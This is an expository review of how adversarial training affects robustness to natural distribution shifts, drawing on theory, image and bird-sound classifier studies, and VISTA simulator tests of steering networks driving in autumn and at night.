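Here κ equals one when the spurious cue is right in every training example and is smaller otherwise. The attack pushes the clusters in each pair together by ε, so it removes a larger fraction of the weaker cue.

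Suppose κ = 1, the core cue has strength c₁ = 1 and the spurious cue has strength c₂ = 2. Training without an attack gives the spurious cue twice the weight of the core cue. Training with ε = 0.5 gives it three times the weight, because the ratio of core to spurious weight becomes 0.5 : 1.5. If the spurious cue is right only half the time in deployment, accuracy there falls from 53.9% to 52.2%. With the strengths swapped (c₁ = 2, c₂ = 1), the ratio goes from 2 : 1 to 1.5 : 0.5, and accuracy rises from 94.9% to 96.5%.

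This explains the benefit at moderate correlations, where a smaller κ makes the spurious cue the weaker one more often, even if its clusters are further apart. When the correlation is very strong, as with a strip of grass or snow along every training road, κ is close to one, and the result depends on which cue is more separable.

The predicted effects can be very small. Wang and colleagues illustrate their theory with a budget of ε = 0.01 and cluster centres between 0.5 and 3. In the example with the stronger spurious cue, that budget lowers accuracy by only about 0.03 percentage points. Many extra crashes would require either a much larger attack relative to the natural spread of the cues or a source of harm outside this model.

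The analysis also simplifies the training. Wang and colleagues train one classifier on clean data, use it to perturb the data once, and train a second classifier on the result. In real adversarial training, the attacker can respond when the model switches to another cue. The researchers repeated their tests with perturbations at every step and found the same pattern, but only for linear classifiers on artificial data with two inputs. They do not offer a full theory of the repeated process. They also acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real data, so no one can yet say which cue is more separable on summer and winter roads.

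### Errors outside the protected regions

In their 2021 paper, Lechner and colleagues tried to predict where the errors of adversarially trained controllers would occur, without reference to particular cues. They began by generalising adversarial training to what they call safety-domain training. A safety domain is a set of inputs D together with an answer z that is correct throughout it. For a robot with a laser scanner, one such set could contain every scan with an obstacle less than 20 centimetres ahead, and the answer would be any command except driving forward. The training objective is

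$$\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\,\max_{x\in D_j} L\big(f_\theta(x),z_j\big)\right]$$

The first term is the standard training loss. The second penalises the worst error in each of the k domains, and λ sets its weight. Ordinary adversarial training uses only the second term, with one domain for each training image, containing every permitted perturbation of that image.

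Lechner and colleagues distinguish three kinds of error, all relative to a tolerance for the loss:

- A transient error is a single input on which the loss exceeds the tolerance, although it stays below the tolerance on all nearby inputs. A car might jerk the wheel for one frame.
- A systematic error is a loss above the tolerance on every input, as with a controller that always pulls to the left.
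- A conditional error is an average loss above the tolerance in one region of inputs and below it everywhere else. A controller that fails only in autumn makes a conditional error.

Their theorem concerns conditional errors. It states that after safety-domain training, the expected loss inside the protected domains is no greater than the expected loss outside them:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L \mid x \in \textstyle\bigcup_j D_j\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[L \mid x \notin \textstyle\bigcup_j D_j\big]$$

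The proof compares the expected loss inside and outside the domains with a safety threshold δ. Training continues until the worst loss in every domain is at most δ, so the expected loss inside the domains is also at most δ. Lechner and colleagues then assume that the loss on new data is at least as high as the average loss on the training data, and that the training loss is at least δ. Under these assumptions, the expected loss outside the domains is at least δ.

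The proof assumes that the average training loss is at least δ, which will practically never be true in ordinary adversarial training. Every training image lies inside its own protected domain, so when training stops, the loss on each image is at most δ. The average can then reach δ only if the loss is exactly δ on every image. The proof can work for domains that contain few or no training images, such as a set of dangerous laser scans, because the training loss can then be higher than δ. However, the theorem as worded places the lower limit on the whole objective, including the safety term, while the proof requires it for the training term alone.

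The theorem also compares two regions for the same network, not adversarial training with standard training. A standard network is usually more accurate near its training data too, so a higher loss outside the protected regions does not show that adversarial training caused harm.

Lechner and colleagues do make that comparison in a further argument, which assumes that a network's performance on one input doesn't depend on inputs more than some distance K away, and that retraining alone doesn't introduce errors. Any extra error from safety-domain training should then lie outside the protected domains but close to their boundaries. (The printed formula places it at least K away, but the assumptions and the surrounding text imply a distance of less than K.) This prediction fits poorly with autumn and night. If K is about the size of the attack budget, night images are much too far away for adversarial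 training to affect them, yet Lechner and colleagues later found that it made driving in unseen conditions worse. If K is large enough to include those images, the argument no longer narrows down where the errors will be. The error types are still useful for describing failures, but the theorem doesn't explain those in the driving study.

### Too few parameters for a smooth fit

The driving study also considers whether the networks were simply too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, showed that a network needs many more parameters to fit data smoothly than to fit it at all. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in the input. For n training examples with d inputs each, and a network with p parameters, the constant must be at least about

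$$\operatorname{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and terms for the noise in the labels. About n parameters can be enough to fit the data, but the output may then be as much as √d times steeper than in a smooth fit. For the driving images, √23,040 is about 150. Keeping the constant low takes about n·d parameters.

The core of the proof is a counting argument. In high dimensions, and under a condition called isoperimetry, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it rarely matches both +1 and −1 labels. The chance that a single function with Lipschitz constant L matches n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can produce roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For one of them to be likely to match, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to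 the formula above.

The networks in the driving study had 440,000, 2.0 million and 7.7 million parameters. With d = 23,040, even the largest has enough parameters to fit only 334 images smoothly, or eleven seconds of video at 30 frames per second, and the smallest has enough for 19 images. If the formula applies literally, all of these networks must have lost some accuracy, some smoothness or both.

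The result probably doesn't apply literally, because neighbouring pixels are strongly related and road images vary in far fewer than 23,040 independent ways. Bubeck and Sellke hope it also holds for this smaller effective dimension, and they cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. If the figure for road images were similar, the largest driving network could smoothly fit about 190,000 of them, and the smallest about 11,000. The capacity argument therefore depends heavily on the effective dimension of these road images, which nobody has measured.

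Bubeck and Sellke tried a similar calculation on the handwritten-digit experiments of Mądry and colleagues. For 60,000 images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the formula requires roughly one to ten million parameters. In the experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison "highly speculative". The theorem concerns ℓ2 smoothness, whereas the experiments used ℓ∞ attacks. It also covers only networks that fit the training labels closely enough to fit some of their noise, so it need not apply when training is stopped early.

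Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, later proved that the same lower limit holds for a wider range of input distributions, provided the network isn't too large relative to the number of examples. Peter also points to theoretical models that remain non-robust no matter how many parameters they have, so having n·d parameters doesn't guarantee a smooth fit.

The laser-guided robot in the 2022 study was trained on 2,705 scans with 541 readings each, so n·d is about 1.46 million. The largest controller had 5.7 million parameters, almost four times as many, yet even the mildest safety-domain training reduced its validation accuracy from 85.2% to 78.7%. More capacity did not prevent the loss of accuracy in this case, although safety-domain training protects much larger regions than an ordinary attack budget does.

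The theorem is about fitting the training data, so a shortage of parameters could help explain why adversarially trained networks drove worse in summer and winter. But the theorem doesn't address a change of season. A network with n·d parameters could fit every summer and winter example smoothly and still rely on the colour of the verge.

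## Evidence from image and sound classifiers

In theory, adversarial training could help or harm when conditions change. Researchers can easily test which happens in image classifiers, because they can run hundreds of existing networks on the same pictures. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Of these classifiers, 86 used techniques meant to make them more robust, often adversarial training.

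### Two measures of robustness

Networks that are more accurate on ordinary images are usually more accurate on shifted ones too, so comparing networks only by their accuracy on shifted images can be misleading. For example, among 78 standard networks, accuracy on the original ImageNet test almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating the original procedure.

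Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β to the standard networks, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect from any ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness, ρ, is how far a network lies above that curve. Relative robustness, τ, is the change in shifted accuracy when an intervention turns a network f into f′:

$$\rho(f') = \operatorname{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f') - \beta\big(\operatorname{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f')\big) \qquad\qquad \tau(f') = \operatorname{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f') - \operatorname{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)$$

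Suppose a standard network classifies 75% of ordinary images and 62% of shifted ones correctly, and after adversarial training the figures are 65% and 54%. If the curve predicts 50% accuracy on shifted images for a network with 65% ordinary accuracy, effective robustness is 54 − 50 = +4 points, but relative robustness is 54 − 62 = −8 points. The adversarially trained network does better on shifted images than the curve predicts, but worse than the standard network. Taori and colleagues say a useful intervention should score above zero on both measures.

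Adversarially trained networks showed this split on video. The test took a frame from a clip and counted the network's worst answer among the 20 or so frames around it, which look much the same to a person. On the ImageNet-Vid-Robust clips, effective robustness averaged +6.7 points, but relative robustness averaged −8.5 for ResNet-50s, a common image network. On a second set, YTBB-Robust, the averages were +4.9 and −0.7. The networks' accuracy fell less across neighboring frames, as one would expect of a smoother function, but it was lower to begin with.

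For larger changes, even the gain in effective robustness mostly disappeared. Across the non-standard networks, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness to attacks and 0.24 with effective robustness to simulated corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. Robustness to some individual corruptions, including changes in brightness, was a better predictor, but networks trained on brightness changes gained little on new photographs. Darkening training images may therefore do little to prepare a network for night.

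Larger and more diverse training sets helped most, but the gains were small. In the best case, the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 to 7.5 points for a network also trained on a collection of 300 million images. Another network trained on the same collection had an effective robustness of −0.23. Quantity alone doesn't seem to explain the gains, because training on as little as a thirty-second of ImageNet lowered accuracy but didn't change effective robustness.

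ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, was an exception. One adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of +22.7 points there and a relative robustness of +5.7. It also had extra layers to remove noise from its internal features, so adversarial training may not explain the whole improvement. Still, a painting often keeps an object's outline while changing its colours and texture, and autumn changes a road in a similar way until leaves cover the edge.

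### Swapping the background

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers for the reliance on spurious features that their linear theory predicts. The classifiers were ResNets of two sizes, each trained with five ℓ2 and five ℓ∞ budgets. Training with the largest ℓ∞ budget, eight steps, reduced the larger network's accuracy on unaltered images from 75.8% to 54.5%.

Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on shifted images by its accuracy on ordinary images, to allow for losses in accuracy on ordinary images. They tested the networks on photographs from ImageNet-C with computer-generated noise, blur and digital damage, but left out the dataset's simulated weather. The ratio was roughly the same for adversarially trained and standard networks. On ObjectNet, for which people photographed household objects at home in unusual positions and against varied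 backgrounds, the ratio was lower for adversarially trained networks. Moayeri and colleagues attribute the difference to ObjectNet breaking the usual link between an object and its background, whereas blur damages both.

The ratio is an imperfect correction, though. Taori and colleagues fitted their baseline on a log-odds scale, so we should expect the ratio to vary with ordinary accuracy. If a shift divided every network's odds of a right answer by four, a network with 80% ordinary accuracy (odds of 4 to 1) would fall to 50% and keep 63% of its accuracy. A network with 60% (odds of 1.5 to 1) would fall to 27% and keep only 45%. Lower ordinary accuracy alone could therefore explain part of the lower ratio on ObjectNet. ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects, not just the background.

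Two further tests isolate the background better. For ImageNet-9, researchers cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from either another picture of the same class or a random class. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two versions. Nine of the ten ℓ2-trained networks had a larger gap than standard networks, but only five of the ten ℓ∞-trained ones did. The bigger network trained with the largest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds came from a random class instead of the same class, compared with 9.7% for its standard counterpart.

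The second test, Waterbirds, consists of pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of training images. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network on these pictures. When the bird and background didn't match, all ten ℓ2-trained networks and six of the ten ℓ∞-trained networks lost more accuracy than standard networks.

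The evidence is weak for ℓ∞ attacks, the kind used in the driving study, because five out of ten is what we would expect from chance. The theory also predicts a mixed result, since ℓ∞ training should favour a background only when it is a larger-scale cue than the object. Moayeri and colleagues found that ℓ∞ training made networks relatively more sensitive to noise in the background when there were ten broad classes, but not when there were 1,000. They suspect that with a few very different classes, it takes a larger change to make one background resemble another, so the background is harder to attack.

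They also ran an experiment in the opposite direction, using standard training on small photographs in ten classes. They tinted most images in five classes red and most in the other five green by raising one colour channel by a quarter of its range. The more reliably the tint matched the class, the better the network did under attack, as long as the test images were tinted the same way. The difference was up to four times as large as on unaltered images. Making images brighter or darker had a similar effect. A network can therefore score well under attack because it relies on overall colour or brightness, which change in autumn and at night.

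### Bird calls in noisy places

Sound classifiers provide the clearest evidence in favour of adversarial training. The networks in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* learned from recordings that typically feature one clear bird call, and were tested on recordings from unattended microphones, with background noise and overlapping calls. Each network received a spectrogram, an image of a sound's energy at each pitch and moment, so attacks work much as they do on photographs.

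The study compared ConvNeXt, a standard image-type network, with AudioProtoPNet, a version of it that classifies sounds by their similarity to learned examples. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how well a network ranks clips containing a species above clips without it, averaged over species. The shift estimate is a distance between training and test recordings in the feature space of a separate bird-sound model.

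| Test recordings | Estimated shift | ConvNeXt, standard | ConvNeXt, adversarial | AudioProtoPNet, standard | AudioProtoPNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Basin | 10,925 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Colombia and Costa Rica | 9,368 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| NIPS4Bplus (Europe) | 8,724 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Sierra Nevada | 7,974 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Sapsucker Woods | 7,945 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
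| Hawaii | 7,692 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| High Sierra Nevada | 7,621 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Mean | | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

Relative robustness, as Taori and colleagues define it, was positive on average for both networks. Gains tended to be larger for larger shifts, but the rank correlation was only 0.43, which could easily be chance with seven test sets. Small differences in the table may also mean little. The researchers trained each network five times and kept the run with the lowest validation loss, so the scores don't show how much results varied between runs.

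The study also tested perturbations chosen to change the network's internal features as much as possible, rather than to maximize its classification loss. Both kinds altered the spectrogram itself, within the same ℓ∞ bound. Targeting the features worked less well, with mean scores of 0.39 for ConvNeXt and 0.41 for AudioProtoPNet. The rank correlation between shift and gain was higher with these perturbations, at 0.75, but still just short of the usual significance threshold.

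An unusually small budget doesn't explain the good results. The budget was 0.1, on spectrograms with a standard deviation of about one after normalisation. In the earlier daytime road image example, eight steps came to 0.2 on the same scale.

The training method is a more likely explanation. Ordinary adversarial training fits the network only to perturbed inputs. The bird study used a method called TRADES, which keeps the loss on the unaltered input and adds a penalty if the perturbation changes the output:

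$$L\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\, L\big(f_\theta(x+\mu), f_\theta(x)\big)$$

The two terms count equally in this study, where λ = 1. During training, the program also perturbed the network's weights in a harmful direction, by up to 0.5% of their size in each layer. This encourages solutions that don't depend on exact weight values.

The weight changes may account for some of the gain. On the recordings used to choose the budget, ConvNeXt scored 0.47 with standard training and 0.56 with a budget of 0.1. A budget of 0.001 already gave 0.53, two-thirds of the improvement. The study didn't test the weight perturbations separately, so one can't tell how much the altered spectrograms contributed. The researchers chose the budget using field recordings from another site, which for a car would be like tuning on images from a season missing from the training set.

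Standard training was otherwise a strong baseline. Both methods added background noise, masked parts of the spectrogram and mixed several recordings together, so adversarial training improved on what heavy augmentation alone achieved. However, there were at most 500 training recordings per species, and Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise ordinary accuracy when data are scarce.

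The type of shift also matters. A noisy microphone adds sound to a call without changing which species made it. Night likewise adds noise to a camera image, so the bird results make it more plausible that adversarial training could help with that noise. The results are less relevant to a verge that has changed colour, if the controller was using the verge to find the road.

### Driving pictures at night

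Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested standard networks on pictures of real roads in *WILDS*, a collection of benchmarks for natural distribution shifts. The pictures came from BDD100K, a set of 100,000 driving videos. The networks had to decide which of nine kinds of object, such as cars, bicycles and traffic lights, appeared in each picture.

Accuracy was higher on pictures taken outside daytime (89.7%) than on a mixture of pictures from all times of day (87.1%). In a second test, networks were trained on pictures from New York and tested on pictures from California, and accuracy fell only from 87.9% to 86.9%. Koh and colleagues left both tests out of the main benchmark because they wanted shifts that reduce accuracy substantially.

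The training data in this test included night images, however. *BDD100K* (2018) describes roughly equal numbers of daytime and night-time videos, and Koh and colleagues kept that balance in their training set of about 65,000 images. Their result shows that a standard network can cope with night when it is trained on plenty of night images. Accuracy may also have risen simply because fewer cyclists and pedestrians are out at night, which would make "no" the right answer more often.

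The task was also relatively easy. Koh and colleagues note that other researchers found worse results at night when networks had to outline objects or draw boxes around them. A pair of tail lights is enough to show that a car is present, but not exactly where its sides are. Steering depends on where things are, above all the edges of the road, so it is probably more like the harder tasks.

### Recent results on corruptions and combined shifts

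Adversarial training still protects a network against only a narrow range of changes to its input. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports that training against ℓ∞ attacks typically weakens protection against ℓ2 attacks. If protection doesn't reliably carry over from one norm to another, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to a new season.

Adversarially trained classifiers are considerably better when they start from large pretrained networks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 1,440 ways of adapting such networks to six small image collections, all using adversarial training against four-step ℓ∞ attacks. The tests covered unaltered images, three types of attack and 11 simulated corruptions, including snow, brightness, contrast and blur. A large convolutional network trained with the TRADES loss did best, averaging 66% accuracy across all collections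 and types of test. On two of the collections, the best networks exceeded 80% accuracy on every type of test.

Networks that did well on one type of test also tended to do well on the others. But every network in the comparison was adversarially trained, so the results can't show whether networks with standard training would have handled snow or poor contrast just as well. The corruptions were also synthetic. The benchmark's researchers acknowledge that a gap remains between these corruptions and real conditions, although they cite later work in which a broad range of synthetic tests predicted natural robustness better than Taori and colleagues' results suggest.

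Real conditions often change in several ways at once. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) built such combinations from image collections with labelled attributes. In one combination, an object's colour might predict its shape in almost all training images, while some background colours appear only in the test images. A controller could face both problems in autumn, with a verge that no longer marks the road and colours it has never encountered.

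Combined shifts were usually harder than single ones. A broken spurious correlation was the hardest single shift, and adding other shifts made almost no further difference. If the same holds on the road, a controller that depends on the verge would do badly in autumn even if the new colours caused no trouble by themselves.

Jeon and colleagues tested ADA and ME-ADA, two methods related to adversarial training that add adversarially altered images to the training set. They did not test ordinary adversarial training. The table compares these two methods with plain training and with two methods that apply everyday image changes, such as rotations and colour adjustments. All the methods use the same small network, ResNet-18. The controlled collections have shifts that the researchers built, and the real-world ones contain wildlife photographs, satellite images and tissue slides.

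| Training method | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pretrained | Real-world, from scratch | Real-world, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
| ADA | 63.0% | 80.2% | 52.9% | 69.7% |
| ME-ADA | 62.4% | 78.3% | 53.8% | 66.4% |
| RandAugment | 71.5% | 85.3% | 51.9% | 68.3% |
| AutoAugment | 69.7% | 85.9% | 52.2% | 70.3% |

Adversarial images clearly helped only pretrained networks on the real-world collections, where ADA gained eight points and nearly matched the best simple augmentation. Elsewhere they made little difference or slightly reduced accuracy. Pretraining helped every method in the table, and it usually made more difference than the choice of method.

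### From classifying pictures to steering

These experiments are all open-loop. They can show whether a training method changes a network's accuracy or its reliance on backgrounds, and they can cover far more networks than anyone could test on a road. Researchers can test a steering network the same way by measuring its error on recorded images from a new season.

Classification accuracy counts every mistake equally, regardless of when it occurs. A 20-second drive filmed at 30 frames per second has 600 frames. A network that errs on 60 isolated frames is 90% accurate, and one that errs on 30 consecutive frames is 95% accurate. The first network's errors may only move the wheel briefly, but at 15 metres per second the second steers wrongly for 15 metres without a break, which could take the car out of its lane in a bend.

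The video-frame results are hard to apply to driving. If adversarial training makes a network's output steadier, a correct command is more likely to stay correct from one frame to the next, but a wrong one may also last longer. The effect on crashes then depends on when the mistakes happen and how well the controller recovers, and accuracy on fixed images doesn't measure either.

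## The driving-simulator test: trained in summer and winter, tested in autumn and at night

Researchers have to let a controller drive to find out when it makes mistakes and whether it recovers. Lechner and colleagues did this in VISTA, a simulator that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built from recordings of real drives. Its images of autumn leaves and dark roads come from a camera on a real car, not from a graphics program.

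### How VISTA makes new camera views

A recording shows the road only from where the human driver took the car. If a network steers half a metre further left, no recorded frame matches what its camera would see. Amini, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Control Policies for End-to-End Autonomous Driving From Data-Driven Simulation*, describe how VISTA produces the missing view.

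The simulator first works out where the steering takes the virtual car. If the car travels at speed v for a time Δt and the network commands a curvature κ, the car turns by an angle Δθ and moves sideways by Δx and forwards by Δy:

$$\Delta\theta = v\,\Delta t\,\kappa, \qquad \Delta x = \frac{1-\cos\Delta\theta}{\kappa}, \qquad \Delta y = \frac{\sin\Delta\theta}{\kappa}$$

Suppose a car is travelling along a straight road at 10 metres per second, and its network wrongly commands κ = 0.02, the curvature of a bend with a 50-metre radius. After one second, the car has turned 0.2 radians (11.5°) and is a metre to the side of where it should be.

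VISTA then picks the recorded frame taken closest to the car's new position. A neural network estimates the distance to each point in that frame, so the simulator can place the pixels in three dimensions and project them into a flat image from the virtual car's viewpoint. VISTA fills any gaps in the new image using the surrounding pixels. It also gives the driving network a narrower view than the original camera captured, so the car can turn slightly without its view extending past the edge of the recorded frame. The driving network receives the new image and outputs the next curvature, and the cycle repeats.

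This works only near the recorded path. The 2020 version could shift the view by up to 1.5 metres and rotate it by up to 15°, and the car in the example would reach the 1.5-metre limit after about 1.2 seconds. A car typically has less than a metre of space to the side within its lane, so the simulator can show the car leaving the lane but not where it ends up.

Many other simulators draw their scenery from computer models. Amini and colleagues found that networks trained only in CARLA, a widely used simulator of this kind, could not drive their real car. A network trained in VISTA drove the car for more than 10 kilometres on a rural test track without the safety driver having to intervene.

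The driving study used a later version of the simulator. In *VISTA 2.0*, Amini, Wang and colleagues (2021) used that version to compare camera controllers that had only copied human driving with controllers that had also practised recovering from bad positions. On recorded daytime images, the copy-only controllers had the smaller mean squared error (0.64 × 10⁻⁵ compared with 3.01 × 10⁻⁵), but they crashed in 8.0% of simulated daytime drives, compared with 0.2% for the controllers with recovery practice. The controllers with recovery practice also did better on a real track, so in this case closed-loop simulation ranked the controllers correctly, unlike the open-loop error on recorded images.

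VISTA is probably less realistic at night than in autumn. It changes the viewpoint but keeps the recorded lighting, so when the virtual car turns, the headlight beam still points where the recorded car's did. Distances may also be harder to estimate from dark images.

### The networks and their drives

A person drove a car around a test track in summer and winter, and the networks learned to predict the curvature of the road ahead from the camera images. The baseline was a small convolutional network, which scans an image with learned filters. Lechner and colleagues compared it with five variants that earlier research suggested might lose less accuracy under adversarial training.

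| Network | Parameters | Difference from the baseline | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 440,000 | – | – |
| Large convolutional network | 7.7 million | More and wider layers | A smooth fit needs many parameters |
| Smooth activation | 440,000 | Each unit computes x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) instead of max(0, x) | Image classifiers became more robust at similar accuracy |
| More weight decay | 440,000 | Training pulls the weights towards zero five times as strongly | Adversarially trained classifiers benefited from it |
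| Weight perturbation | 440,000 | Training also perturbs the weights in a harmful direction | It improved adversarially trained networks on new data |
| Vision transformer | 2.0 million | The network divides the image into 40 patches and learns how they relate | Transformers seemed more robust in image tests |

Lechner and colleagues trained these designs with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 (standard training) to 8. They generated the perturbations with I-FGSM, and each training run lasted 900,000 steps, with 64 images per step.

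Every network then drove 100 times in each of the four conditions. The summer and winter drives used recordings that were not in the training data. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road. No run included attacks on the images, so the crash counts measure how much adversarial training harms normal driving, but not how much it helps against an attacker.

### What the crash counts show

Most of the standard networks completed all 200 summer and winter runs without a crash. They crashed between 0 and 7 times in 100 autumn runs, depending on the design, and between 36 and 71 times at night.

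Adversarial training made every design drive worse in the unseen conditions, most of all in autumn. At large budgets, no network drove safely even in summer and winter. Lechner and colleagues conclude that no adversarially trained network could handle autumn or night, and that standard training gave the best driving in all four conditions.

Both kinds of training therefore failed at night. A controller that leaves the road in 36 of 100 runs is unusable, and adversarial training made the result worse. The autumn result is more informative because nearly all the standard controllers could handle the new season, while the adversarially trained ones could not.

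Some variants reduced the damage. The large convolutional network and the vision transformer drove best at large budgets, which fits the argument that a smooth fit needs more parameters. However, the large convolutional network also had batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers during training, and the baseline did not, so the improvement may not be due to size alone. The transformer had only about a quarter as many parameters as the large convolutional network, so the number of parameters can't explain everything. More weight decay helped only at small budgets, and the networks with smooth activations drove worse.

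The same paper reports tests on gesture recognition and laser-guided navigation, and concludes overall that the loss of ordinary accuracy outweighs the gains from these improvements by an order of magnitude.

### Lost skill or sensitivity to the season?

An adversarially trained controller could fail in autumn because it is a worse driver in all conditions, or because it depends more on things that change with the season. The explanation based on spurious cues predicts the second kind of failure, in which the controller does worse in autumn than an equally skilled standard controller.

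At large budgets, the networks also left the road in summer and winter, so a general loss of skill must account for a substantial part of the crashes. In the terms of Lechner and colleagues' 2021 paper, this loss isn't a purely conditional error, because it isn't confined to one region of inputs.

It is tempting to look at the extra crashes in each condition and attribute any excess in autumn to the shift. But crash counts don't grow in proportion to a controller's errors. Suppose that a drive has 20 bends, that the car has the same chance of leaving the road at each one, and that adversarial training multiplies this chance by 20 in every condition:

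| Condition | Risk per bend, standard | Crashes in 100 runs, standard | Risk per bend, adversarial | Crashes in 100 runs, adversarial | Extra crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 0.05% | 1 | 1% | 18 | 17 |
| Autumn | 0.25% | 5 | 5% | 64 | 59 |
| Night | 3.4% | 50 | 68% | 100 | 50 |

These numbers are invented, but the standard controller's crash counts for autumn and night are within the ranges that Lechner and colleagues found. Both controllers in the example are five times as likely to leave the road at an autumn bend as at a summer one, so adversarial training has not made the controller more sensitive to autumn. Yet adversarial training adds more than three times as many crashes in autumn as in summer, and more in autumn than in either of the other two conditions. A uniform loss of skill can therefore produce the pattern in the driving study.

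This problem can also affect networks trained with small budgets. One of them could have lost skill and still have driven perfectly in the summer and winter tests, so frequent crashes in autumn wouldn't be enough to show that it was sensitive to the season. Even if the runs are independent, zero crashes in 200 runs is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 1.5%. A controller whose crash rate rose 20-fold, from 0.05% to 1%, would still have about a 13% chance of completing all 200 runs without a crash.

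In the study, adversarially trained networks crashed more in the unseen conditions than standard networks of the same design, so their relative robustness was negative. The study doesn't show how much of the difference came from greater sensitivity to the season.

### How one could separate the two

Effective robustness addresses this question by comparing a network with standard networks that do equally well in ordinary conditions. Using it here would require standard controllers that drive badly in summer. If an adversarially trained controller crashes in 20 of 100 summer runs and 75 of 100 autumn runs, the right comparison is with standard controllers that also crash in about 20 summer runs. If those crash in 60 autumn runs, the adversarially trained controller has 15 more autumn crashes than its summer driving would predict. If they crash in 75, it has no more than predicted.

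The driving study has too few weak standard controllers to fit a curve. Most of its standard networks never crashed in summer or winter, so those networks all sit at the same point. Taori and colleagues' log-odds scale doesn't help, because the log-odds of never crashing are infinite. Researchers could obtain weaker standard controllers by stopping training early or using less data, though these might be weak in different ways from adversarially trained ones.

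A finer measure of driving would help too. VISTA 2.0 records how far a car is from the centre of its lane, which can show that a controller has become less steady well before it starts to crash. Harder summer drives, for example at higher speed or with the car starting at an angle to the road, would also help distinguish between controllers that now all have perfect scores.

Researchers could also add autumn recordings to the training data for both kinds of controller. If an adversarially trained controller still crashed in 60 of 100 autumn runs, unfamiliarity with autumn would explain little of the failure, but if it crashed in only five, unfamiliarity would explain most of it. The same comparison for standard controllers would show how much unfamiliarity matters without adversarial training.

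VISTA 2.0 partly makes this comparison for night. Its recordings included both day and night, and the camera controllers trained only to copy human driving crashed in just 0.8% of night runs, a tenth of their daytime rate. Darkness alone evidently doesn't make a road undrivable in this simulator, so the 36 to 71 night crashes of the standard controllers in the driving study were probably largely due to the lack of night images in training. However, the two studies may have used different roads, and in the original VISTA experiments, controllers learned more slowly at night than by day because lane markings and other cues were harder to see.

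### Why autumn might suffer more than night

Standard controllers crashed far more often at night (71 of 100 runs) than in autumn (7 of 100). Adversarial training added more crashes in autumn, which may be partly because night crashes could rise by at most 29, compared with 93 in autumn.

The cues a controller uses may also matter. Suppose adversarial training has made it rely on the verge. At night, much of the verge is too dark to see, but the headlights may still light the road just ahead. In autumn, leaves can make the verge misleading, which could well be worse than not seeing it. Normalisation could widen the difference, because it cancels more of the change at night than in autumn.

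The autumn and night recordings may also differ in ways unrelated to leaves or light, such as the number of sharp bends. In VISTA 2.0, the controllers that had only copied human driving crashed in 14.6% of urban runs and 9.4% of rural ones, so the choice of road alone can considerably change how often a controller crashes. Driving the same stretch of road in all four conditions would rule this out. Even then, autumn and night each change many things at once. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) instead breaks down the robustness of vision-based driving by individual factors.

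### How far the result extends

The crash counts rest on very few training runs. The first version of the paper covered 435 networks, including 150 for the gesture experiment and 240 for the laser experiment, where Lechner and colleagues repeated each training run with five random seeds. That leaves 45 for driving, one for each combination of five designs and nine budgets. The variant with weight perturbation is not among the five designs. With 100 test runs per condition, a crash rate near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points from chance variation between runs. This standard error doesn't include the variation between networks trained in the same way, which the study did not measure for driving.

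This matters most for comparisons between individual designs. Chance variation between runs can't explain the gap between 36 and 71 night crashes, but one network may have had a luckier training run than another. The broader finding is more reliable because adversarial training made all the designs worse.

The training settings may have put adversarial training at a disadvantage. All the networks had the same learning rate and number of steps, and only one variant changed the weight decay. Lechner and colleagues cite research showing that such settings need to be chosen more carefully for adversarial training. Better settings for each budget might have prevented some of the crashes in summer and winter, and perhaps some in autumn.

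The study also used only ℓ∞ attacks, generated with I-FGSM. Moayeri and colleagues' theory and image tests suggest that ℓ2 attacks would increase reliance on spurious cues more consistently. The study did not try the TRADES loss in the driving test, although bird-call classifiers trained with TRADES and weight perturbation improved under a natural shift.

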